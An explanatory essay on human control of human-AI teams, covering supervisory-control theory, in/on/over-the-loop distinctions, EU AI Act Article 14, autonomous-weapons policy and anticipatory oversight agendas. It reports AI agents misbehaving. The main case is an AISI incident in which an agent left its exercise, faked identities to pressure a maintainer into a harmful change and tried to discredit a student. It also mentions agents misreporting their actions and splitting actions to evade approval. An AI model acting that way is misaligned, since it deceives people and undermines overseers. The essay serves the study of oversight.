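# Where humans should sit in the control of human-AI teams: choosing goals, setting limits or deciding actions

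## Three levels of control and what a person does at each

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that must coordinate to finish a task. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside a detection program and a programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug, then checks the fix. Most researchers who study these teams hold that a person should be in charge. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies research review written with military teams in mind, gives an ethical reason, that people are legally and morally responsible for their actions, and a practical one, that they perform better when they stay engaged.

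A person in charge of a human-AI team can choose its goal and plan, set the limits within which the machine works, or decide individual steps as they come up. The choice matters more now that AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps by themselves, work for longer between human decisions.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, whose operators work the arms and sensors and leave part of the job to a computer. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person directs an automated system that runs the process itself. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, traced the term to the way a supervisor works with staff. The supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for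 the supervisor. How involved the supervisor must be depends on how capable the staff are.

### Goals, limits and actions

Supervised systems form a hierarchy. Goals and specifications pass down it, while results and information about resources and limitations pass back up. Sheridan and Hennessy added that the reason for a decision lies one level above it and the means of carrying it out lie one level below.

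The lower levels also run faster. An airline crew settles the destination and route before departure and may not change either for hours. The flight management computer turns the route into headings and altitudes that change every few minutes, and the autopilot corrects the aircraft's pitch and roll continuously. When a pilot makes a single decision, such as entering a new altitude, the autopilot makes hundreds of small adjustments to carry it out.

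A person can control such a hierarchy at three levels. At the policy level, the person chooses the goal and the strategy or plan for reaching it ("policy" here means a course of action). At the constraint level, the person sets limits on what the machine may do, including the conditions under which it must stop and ask. At the action level, the person may carry out single steps, approve them in advance or veto them.

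*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that illustrates all three levels. The leader of a research group puts an AI agent in charge of her professional correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour from collaborators, students, journalists and administrators, and some of the material is confidential.

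At the policy level, she decides what the correspondence is for. She might want to protect time for research while staying easy for her students to reach, and she would have to decide which takes priority when the two conflict. At the constraint level, she might allow the agent to book any free slot in her calendar, forbid it to send unpublished manuscripts outside the group, and require it to ask before answering a journalist. At the action level, she decides on a single message, such as whether the agent should tell a particular student that Thursday is impossible.

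She does not choose all of the limits. Her institution's confidentiality policy and her funder's conditions bind both her and the agent. So although the constraint level sits between goals and actions in the hierarchy, its limits do not all follow from the goals, and the person who sets a limit need not be the person who chose the plan.

The levels matter because different mistakes become visible at each. Baum and colleagues imagine a week in which the agent has a reasonable basis for every refusal it sends, such as a slot that was taken or a topic that was peripheral. Yet most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice, after journalists and collaborators have booked. The research leader would reject that pattern at once if she saw it, but no single message reveals it, and she could have approved each refusal in good conscience. Conversely, well-chosen priorities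 would not prevent the agent from sending a confidential attachment to the wrong address.

### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring its execution, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience in order to plan better. Baum and colleagues call the second step teaching, which suits an agent that takes its instructions in ordinary language. The count is not sacred. Sheridan, in *Automation*, a short statement of the same scheme, listed six functions by separating the diagnosis of a problem from the intervention that follows. Applied to the correspondence agent, the five functions spread over the hierarchy like this:

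| Function | What the research leader does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the correspondence should achieve and what comes first | Policy |
| Teach | Puts the goals and limits into the agent's instructions and settings | Constraint, and the link from policy to the machine |
| Monitor | Looks at drafts and sent messages while the agent works | Action |
| Intervene | Stops a message, or answers it herself | Action |
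| Learn | Reads the record of the week and revises her instructions | Back up to policy and constraint |

The functions also run at different speeds. In the 1984 scheme, monitoring and small adjustments form an inner loop with little or no delay. A longer loop leads from intervention back to new instructions, and the longest leads from learning back to planning. The research leader is in the inner loop when she corrects a draft and in the longest when she notices after a month that her students have stopped writing to her.

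A machine can take over part of any of these functions. Sheridan and Hennessy gave the example of a nuclear power plant, where an automatic system responds to the most extreme abnormalities by inserting control rods or injecting coolant. The operators take the follow-up actions and handle less threatening failures entirely themselves. Their simplest case of supervisory control is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. This is an override, in which a person replaces or cancels a machine's decision, and it happens entirely at the action level.

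Baum and colleagues conclude that supervision of AI agents shifts mainly to the planning and teaching beforehand and the learning afterwards, because watching every step defeats the purpose of having an agent and people's attention drifts anyway. A major question for the evidence is whether supervision still works after this shift.

### Why one scale from manual to automatic is not enough

The best-known description of how people and computers share control is a ten-step scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's undersea work. At step 1 the person does everything without help. The computer offers a set of options at step 2, narrows them at step 3 and suggests one at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before going ahead. At steps 7 to 9 it acts first and then informs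 the person, either always (7), only on request (8) or only if it decides to (9). At step 10 it acts on its own, ignoring the person.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens improved on the single score in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own degree of automation. The stages are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A single score would hide the differences between stages in the correspondence agent, which might collect and sort the mail with no human help, propose an answer to each message, and send nothing without approval.

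The scale and its four-stage successor measure how much of a given task the machine performs. They leave out the most important information, which is what decisions the person keeps, including who chose the task and who set its limits. Suppose two research leaders have agents that send messages without approval and report afterwards, which is step 7 on the scale. One leader spent a week writing down her priorities, her rules about manuscripts and the cases in which the agent must ask. The other switched the agent on with its default settings. Both get the same score for sending mail, but the first has far more control over what her agent does.

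The scale has also led people to treat control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains, the person loses. The National Academies committee called that a misreading of what Sheridan meant. The first research leader shows why, since writing good limits lets her hand over more of the individual steps while giving up less of what she cares about.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers, lawyers and soldiers more often talk about a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". These phrases have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons, and people use them loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, tried to define them by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. In their definition, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without a human contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default,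 but the person can prevent, modify or override it.

The test shows a break in the ten-step scale between step 5, approval, and step 6, a veto window, even though step 6 seems to give the machine only a little more authority. Baum and Laux point out that the person's role changes in kind between these steps, because the process stops if the person is absent at step 5 but continues if they are absent at step 6.

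Human-factors researchers have long called the two arrangements management by consent, in which the machine acts only after a person approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless a person stops it in time. Suppose the research leader spends an afternoon in a seminar with her phone off. Under management by consent, she comes back to a hundred unsent drafts and some irritated correspondents. If the agent instead sends each draft after a ten-minute delay, she comes back to a hundred sent messages, good and bad. The choice between the two therefore depends largely on whether it would do more harm to hold up good actions or to let bad ones through.

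Pilots seem to reason this way. In the survey reported in *Automation Management Strategies*, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred management by consent, and the reason they cited most was control. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. About 78% had been surprised by their automation at some point, which may help explain the general preference for consent. But a pilot who likes giving consent may still give it badly. In the flights described in *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, 30 pilots often failed to notice what was wrong with the action they were approving.

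A person "over the loop", a more recent term, controls a system's goals and constraints but takes no part in running it. Baum and Laux treat much the same role as a special form of being on the loop, which they call anticipatory. The person sets boundaries before the system operates and revises them after seeing how it behaved. They distinguish this from two reactive forms. In the synchronous form, a person watches the system run and can step in at once. In the asynchronous form, the person reviews its work periodically, as the reviewers did in the three-month study *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), and can correct only what the system does next.

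The labels correspond roughly to the three levels. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves single actions, which is management by consent at the action level. "Human on the loop" usually means that a person can veto single actions, which is management by exception at the same level. "Human over the loop" refers to the constraint and policy levels.

The fit is loose, however, because "in" and "on" describe a person's causal role in a decision without specifying which decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car. The car cannot set or change its destination without the driver, so the driver is in the loop for a policy-level decision. It also needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, so the driver is in the loop at the action level. It reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for the choice of route. In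 an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to object, though the driver may be able to adjust the braking sensitivity in advance. Since one person can hold all four positions in the same car, saying that a system "has a human in the loop" tells readers very little unless the decision is also named.

Control at one level can also activate control at another. If the research leader rules that the agent must ask before it answers a journalist, she uses the constraint level to require management by consent for those replies, and leaves the rest of the mail to run by exception or with no check at all. Passing a decision to a person when a stated condition is met is called escalation, and it is the main way to bring someone who works above the action level back to it.

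### What makes oversight meaningful

A person can have a place in the hierarchy without overseeing anything. Baum and Laux describe someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judging any of them. By their causal test this person is in the loop, because nothing happens without the click, but is not an overseer. European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which many readers take to require a person somewhere in the chain. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. On Baum and Laux's reading, approving without judgment could satisfy the wording of Article 22 but would not satisfy Article 14.

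Oversight is meaningful when the person has four things:

- information about the situation and about what the machine is doing
- time to use that information before the outcome is settled
- the competence to judge what they see
- the authority to change the outcome

A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies committee summarised, set slightly different requirements: freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to engage with it, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The first two amount to authority, while the last two need both information and competence, since a person with all the data on a machine may still be unable to predict what it will do next.

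In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) name causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions as conditions for effective oversight. Causal power is close to authority, but the person's interventions must also work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains epistemic access as knowing enough about the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences. The list of information, time, competence and authority takes the other two conditions for granted. A reviewer may have all four and still approve things without checking them, out of boredom or indifference. It takes experiments to find out whether people who can check a machine do so, particularly when the machine is usually right. Sterz and colleagues also note that the access or power a person needs varies with the setting, so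 the conditions are thresholds that depend on the stakes. The research leader needs far less of each to oversee her meeting schedule than to oversee what leaves the group under embargo.

The need for time raises another distinction, between stopping a failure and finding one. Suppose she reads the agent's log every Friday. She has the whole record and all the time she wants, and nobody is better qualified to judge it. But if the agent sent out a confidential manuscript on Tuesday, by Friday she can only affect next week's messages. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word control for measures taken before or during operation that prevent failures. Oversight, in their usage, mostly works after the fact or through governance, by detecting failures, correcting them and giving people reasons to avoid the next one. They argue that oversight prevents harm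 only through some control. For example, an alarm that alerts a person to an anomaly is useful only if the person can then switch something off.

Their usage is narrower than the common one. For Baum and Laux, as for most lawyers, the term "overseer" includes a person who watches in real time and can step in, and the four conditions apply to that person as much as to the Friday reader. The boundary also depends on how one describes the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a human inspector at the end of a factory line, who can be called an outside overseer of the line or a control inside a larger system that includes both. Whether the check comes before the product ships does not depend on the description. A manuscript that must not leak has to be checked before it is sent. For a pattern of neglected students, a check after a week is probably soon enough, and the pattern may not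 be visible any earlier.

Each of the four conditions becomes harder to meet as machines improve. Time is the first to run short. At 36 messages an hour, the research leader has to decide on one every 100 seconds for as long as the agent runs, and a faster agent leaves even less time to read each message. Less obviously, the person may no longer be more competent than the machine. Sheridan and Hennessy wrote in 1984 that, for most complex processes, the human supervisor was thought to be "far better at optimizing in nonroutine circumstances" than any computer-based control. Supervisory control developed on that assumption, with the machine doing the routine work and the person, who understood more, standing by for the rest. If the machine also handles unusual cases better, a person who overrides it may make things worse.

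The pressure differs across the three levels. A research leader who cannot read every message can still decide what her correspondence is for, and may have months to do so. But she then depends on the agent following her goals and limits, and on being able to tell when it hasn't. The question is which positions still give a person the information, time, competence and authority that meaningful oversight needs as the machine gets faster and better.

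## The case for a person who decides each action

The most familiar safeguard on an AI agent is to make it show a person each action and wait for approval before taking it. Coding agents do this with permission prompts. Defenders of this approach usually admit that it is slow, but they accept the delay because approval is the last chance to stop a harmful action, after which people can only repair the damage.

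Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that someone has to judge an AI agent's actions while it runs. An agent may delete files without telling its user, publish private data or make an unauthorised payment, and some of these mistakes are irreversible. Developers cannot find all such failures in advance, because they build agents to choose their own steps in situations that nobody specified. Testing long chains of actions also costs more than most companies that deploy agents can afford. Checking the results afterwards is unreliable, since agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

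Automatic monitors and fixed limits, such as a spending cap, also work while the agent runs, so the limits of testing alone do not show that a person must judge its actions. A person's advantage is knowledge of the present situation that nobody put into the machine. Suppose the research leader's correspondence agent proposes declining a student's request for a meeting because the request came late and the week is full. The leader heard that morning that the student is thinking of dropping out. The agent has no way of knowing this, and no instruction she wrote last month covers it, but she can change the reply in a few seconds.

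The facts at the time of an action matter most when the action cannot be undone. A person who wrongly lets an agent decline a meeting can offer another one the next day, but she cannot take back a leaked manuscript.

### A harmful change that a reviewer refused

An incident in July 2026 tested this argument. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was running AI agents on a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent left the exercise and proposed a harmful change to a public open-source software project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

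According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student in Texas helped the maintainer by examining the change and warning about it, and the agent then used a fake account to try to discredit the student. AISI found no real-world harm from the episode.

This is good evidence that approval can work as a last line of defence. The change could not enter the project without a maintainer's agreement, and the two people who looked at it had the time and skill to judge it. They were also independent, since neither was using the agent or waiting for it to finish a task. AISI's own staff were in a worse position because their general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic only after the agent had acted, although they then shut down every run within an hour.

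This case is weaker evidence that approval should be the main defence. AISI credits human judgment but adds that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Its planned remedies are tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens, neither of which relies on a person approving each step. A single refusal also doesn't show how many maintainers would have accepted the same change when busy.

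The incident also showed that an agent needing a person's consent to finish its task may try to influence that person, a problem the usual argument for approval leaves out. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and its investigators think the deception was a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. An approver therefore has to judge both the proposed action and the agent's case for it.

### Lethal force and the particular attack

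The demand for a human decision is strongest when the action could kill someone. Whether an attack is lawful depends on facts that can change within minutes, such as whether the people at a site are fighters, whether they are trying to surrender, and how many civilians are nearby. As most governments use the term, an autonomous weapon can select and strike targets without further human intervention once it is activated. The person who activates it may not know whom it will hit, or exactly when and where.

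In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. It proposed limiting the area, duration and scale of use of other autonomous weapons so that a person can still judge each attack. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls for new international law "to ensure human control over force". It also objects to digital dehumanisation, its term for the loss of human value when technology makes decisions about using force against people.

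Some soldiers make a similar case. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment and opens with a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Soldiers who decide for themselves can also kill the wrong people, as Ramos admits in the title. The case for human judgment therefore has to rest on something other than people being free of error, such as their ability to take in facts that no one anticipated, or the belief that a person should make the decision to kill and answer for it.

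Governments have not turned this into a treaty. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, met in Geneva. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,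 called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners pointed out that states had been discussing the subject for 14 years.

Without a treaty, countries set their own rules on how much human involvement an attack needs. The main US text is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023, and its categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the targets. An operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets itself, but the operator can step in. A fully autonomous weapon needs no further human intervention after activation. Just Security's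 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with a human in the loop and the operator-supervised category with a human on the loop.

The directive allows all of these, so it does not require a person to approve each strike. An article in War on the Rocks defends that reading. It argues that talk of a "loop" implies continuous oversight of individual engagements, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. In its view, the accountable human judgment lies in authorising force before anyone deploys the weapon. The article adds that US forces are preparing to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and that a weapon that has to wait for approval is useless when the link is down.

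Allied governments use similarly flexible wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight," and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

The American wording may soon change. According to Mondaq's summary, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what safeguards would accompany any change that curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. The deadline passed in early September, and the 2023 text still appears to be current.

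The Pentagon and the campaigners therefore both endorse human judgment but disagree about what the person should judge. The Pentagon's approach allows a commander to judge whether to release a weapon into an area under given conditions, while the strictest view requires a person to judge the attack on these particular people. The Red Cross position shows that these two judgments can be close. A commander who releases a weapon that may operate only for ten minutes, over a stretch of sea that holds nothing but warships, is nearly deciding on the particular attack, but one who releases a weapon that may search for targets for a week across a populated province has judged almost nothing about the people it kills.

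### What Article 14 requires

European civilian law also stops short of requiring approval for each action. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* covers high-risk AI systems, which developers must design so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who carry it out must be able to:

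- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure

All of this is compatible with a system that acts by default while a person watches. A person on the loop is enough to pass the causal test that Baum and Laux propose.

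Article 14 makes one exception and requires people to approve each action based on remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd to a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The recitals of the EU AI Act call this an "enhanced human oversight requirement" and justify it by the serious consequences of a wrong match. But the requirement has a large gap. It does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum authorities where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, and those authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

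Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed it without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education or the administration of justice. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, or serve as its safety component, it will apply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit Article 14 and other requirements for products where sector-specific law already gives equivalent protection.

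Many AI agents may fall outside Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The research leader's correspondence agent, for example, is probably not high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems built to run largely on their own. Anyone who wants a person to approve an agent's actions will mostly need reasons other than this law.

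### Who answers for the result

One reason to have a person decide each action is that somebody must be answerable when things go wrong. Stanciuc's headline quotes a short version of this argument, "You cannot hold a machine accountable". Philosophers call the underlying problem the responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that when a machine learns from experience, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do, and that people cannot fairly be held responsible for what they could neither predict nor control.

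Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered a case in which an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned of the risk and could not have foreseen this act. The commander ordered the weapon into battle but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be properly punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that no one could justly be blamed. Because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he argued that using such a weapon is unethical.

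Having a person approve each action seems to close this gap in responsibility. An officer who looked at the target and approved the strike, or an accountant who looked at the payment and released it, knew what would happen and chose it. Others may share the responsibility, including those who set the machine's rules, but whoever made the decision is the clearest one to hold responsible.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the approver really decides. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a tool from the theory of computation to describe this. They model the machine as a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outcomes, leaving aside the option of stopping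 the machine altogether. This gives three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Real questions | What the driver does when a machine plans a route |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Accepts or rejects a single route |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the output | Chooses from a list of finished routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Settles timing, stops and type of route as the plan develops |

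A yes-or-no approval is trivial monitoring if "no" ends the matter, because the approver can prevent an outcome but can't shape it. That is still an important safety role, and it was enough for the maintainer in the AISI incident. But it is a weak basis for treating the approver as the author of everything they approve.

Chiodo and colleagues also find a trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. A person who answers many questions along the way learns more about how the result came about, but their contributions are then hard to separate from the machine's. If someone only signs at the end, it is easy to name who is responsible, but that person may understand very little and can be blamed for a result they did not control.

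The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little real control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technical system. Early accounts of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's cases, blamed the operators for failing to notice that a relief valve was stuck open. But the light on their control panel showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, not whether it had closed.

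Chiodo and colleagues sort the failures of such arrangements into five groups. Only one, which includes fatigue and automation bias, concerns the human component. The others come from the machine, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable workplace demands. A company that gives a reviewer eight seconds per case has caused a workflow failure, but any bad case that gets through is recorded under the reviewer's name.

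Defenders of approval can reply that Elish's argument condemns bad conditions for approving and leaves approval itself untouched. The Three Mile Island operators needed an indicator that showed the valve's position, and removing the operators would not have supplied one. Mitchell and colleagues reason this way about AI agents. They believe that current agents make good oversight nearly impossible. The same person has to pursue their own goal with the agent and police it at the same time, while reading a long and fast stream of plans, tool calls and intermediate results. Users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Yet Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to fix these conditions, and they do not want to abandon human oversight. Their proposals include:

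- deliberate pauses at important points in the agent's work
- interfaces that help a person regain a grasp of the situation
- training to recognise signs of fatigue
- rotation of reviewers to protect their attention
- practice that preserves their own skill at the task

The reply is sound but gives too little weight to incentives. An organisation that can blame the approver has less reason to pay for better conditions, so the faulty arrangement can continue even after it fails. A fairer rule would hold approvers responsible only to the extent that they had the information, time, competence and authority to decide otherwise. Whoever set those conditions would bear the rest of the responsibility, even if an approver had signed off in eight seconds.

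Good conditions for review also take time and people. An organisation can give a reviewer twenty minutes, a second opinion and an independent source of information for a few decisions a day, but not for every command that a coding agent runs.

### Approval only for irreversible, high-stakes acts

Because good conditions are hard to provide, many defenders of approval argue that a person should decide only actions that are both irreversible and serious, and that the agent should handle the rest within its limits. The two-person rule in Article 14 is an example of this approach.

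A simple calculation shows why the narrowing makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, *H* the irreparable harm it could do, *d* the chance that the approver notices the problem, and *c* the cost of stopping to ask. Asking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, the approver catches half of those, and each interruption costs $2 of someone's time. The check is then worth $50 for an action that could do $100,000 of lasting damage, but only five cents for one that could do $100.

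The chance that a person notices a problem probably also depends on how often they have to make a decision. If only one message in fifty needs the research leader's decision, she gets one about every 83 minutes instead of every 100 seconds, and has time to read it properly. If people examine rare requests more carefully than constant ones, requiring approval for only those messages might stop more serious harm than requiring it for every message, though that depends on how well people catch errors in practice.

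The narrower rule misses harm that builds up from small actions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. When a later version ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. If expensive giveaways had required approval, a person would have reviewed the console giveaway, but each discount would have gone through without review.

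An agent can also get around the approval rule, deliberately or by accident, by splitting a serious action into steps that each look harmless, or it may fail to recognise that a step is irreversible. If the agent judges which actions are serious enough to need approval, the safeguard is only as reliable as that judgment.

Someone therefore has to say in advance which actions need approval, although the original argument was that nobody can list every situation an agent will meet. The best answer is to list kinds of effect, which are far fewer than situations. A rule might require approval before an agent deletes the only copy of something, moves more than a set amount of money, publishes anything outside the organisation or uses force against a person. Such a rule would have stopped the agent in the AISI incident before its change reached the maintainer, if the software around the agent had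 enforced the rule rather than leaving the agent to decide whether it applied.

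## The case for a person who sets the limits

A rule that sends every payment above a set amount to a person is itself a limit that someone wrote in advance. Some researchers would make such limits the main form of control, so that people see an individual action only when it meets a condition they have set.

Setting limits saves time and can prevent slow harms that a person approving one action at a time would miss, such as the correspondence agent's repeated refusals to students. An instruction to put students ahead of journalists could have changed the whole pattern.

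### Writing the agenda

Baum and colleagues call this practice anticipatory oversight and the person's advance instructions a normative agenda. Like the theorists of supervisory control, they start from the way managers delegate to staff. Delegation works with human staff because they learn much of what the manager cares about from training, colleagues and conversation. An AI agent has no such history in the workplace, and talking to it may not change how it behaves afterwards, so the manager has to write down what an employee would have learned.

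An agenda is a structured set of rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions. In the research leader's case it might contain:

- purposes and their order of priority, such as protecting her research time, but never at her students' expense
- authorisation boundaries, which settle what actions, data and people are in scope, such as a ban on sending unpublished manuscripts outside the group
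- considerations for the agent to weigh where no rule settles the case, such as her duties as a supervisor
- escalation triggers, such as a request unlike any the agent has handled, or a week in which refusals to students pass a set share

The agenda includes considerations because rules have exceptions that the people who write them do not foresee. Suppose the leader lets the agent decline unsolicited media requests, and then an old collaborator writes to her as a journalist. The permission no longer makes sense, but the rule contains no exception for this case. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to state reasons that other reasons can outweigh, rather than a closed list of rules. However, a machine that weighs reasons can go wrong in more ways than one that checks a list.

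Some of the leader's rules come from her roles, but those roles can also conflict. When a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, for example, she has to say which comes first.

Writing all this down has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues list three kinds of mechanism, which they expect to work together. Alignment shapes the agent's dispositions so that it responds to the reasons in the agenda. Internal containment works within the agent's decision process to restrict what it can do, for example by blocking a tool. External containment surrounds the agent with sandboxes, monitors and tripwires that hand control back to a person.

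The agenda then goes through a repeating cycle of specification, action and inspection. First the leader writes it, perhaps after trying a draft on simulated messages. Then the agent works under it. Finally, she reads what the agent did, compares it with what she wrote, and revises the agenda. She often discovers commitments she did not know she had. If the agent has forwarded unpublished manuscripts half a dozen times, each time for a decent reason, she may realize she wants a stricter confidentiality rule than her institution has.

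Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because they expect each round to improve the agenda. That improvement depends heavily on the inspection, which takes regular attention. They concede that a person without support will fail at the inspection even if the software is sound.

### Near and distant reasons

The theory behind the agenda comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats asked for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they called tracking and tracing.

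A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that it would act differently if those reasons were different. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a correspondence agent may have never leaked a manuscript only because nobody has asked it for one.

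The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The condition is modelled on the case of a drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, the condition is not met, because no one person has both kinds of understanding.

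Neither condition requires a person to be close to the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that people can have control in the morally relevant sense from a distance in time and space. They disagreed with critics who insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. But they did not endorse the weapons of 2018. They thought these weapons were likely to fail at tracking what the law of war requires, and they doubted that commanders understood such systems well enough.

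A later paper, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019), explains what kind of reason a distant person can supply by ordering reasons according to how closely they bear on an action. A near reason is an intention such as braking now for this pedestrian. A distant reason is a plan or value that covers many actions, such as getting home safely. A self-driving car might handle every junction well and still put speed ahead of the owner's safety. Approving single actions mainly involves near reasons. Baum and colleagues present the agenda as a way to make an agent track the distant ones.

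Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn that, on an older engineering view of driving, a person who supplies only a general plan may count as being in control while holding "very loose reins". An agenda that says only "be considerate to students" would be an example. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a study of partially automated driving, describes the usual remedy. Designers define the conditions in which the system can track people's reasons (its "moral operational design domain"), and outside those conditions control and responsibility pass back to a person.

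Another difficulty is whose reasons count. Veluwenkamp points out in *Reasons for meaningful human control* (2022) that on many moral theories a good reason is a reason for everybody. If so, showing that a machine tracks good reasons cannot single out anyone as responsible for it. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons in an agenda belong to a particular person through her roles. Only the research leader, for example, has the duty to supervise these students. This answer works for one person with a clear role, and they limit their account to that case. It does not yet cover an agent that serves a whole department or one whose principal is a company.

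### Four ways the agenda can fail

When a delegation goes wrong, people can use the agenda to look for the cause. Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by where in the cycle they arise.

| Failure | Example with the correspondence agent | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never writes that supervision outranks other meetings, so the agent treats it as routine | The leader |
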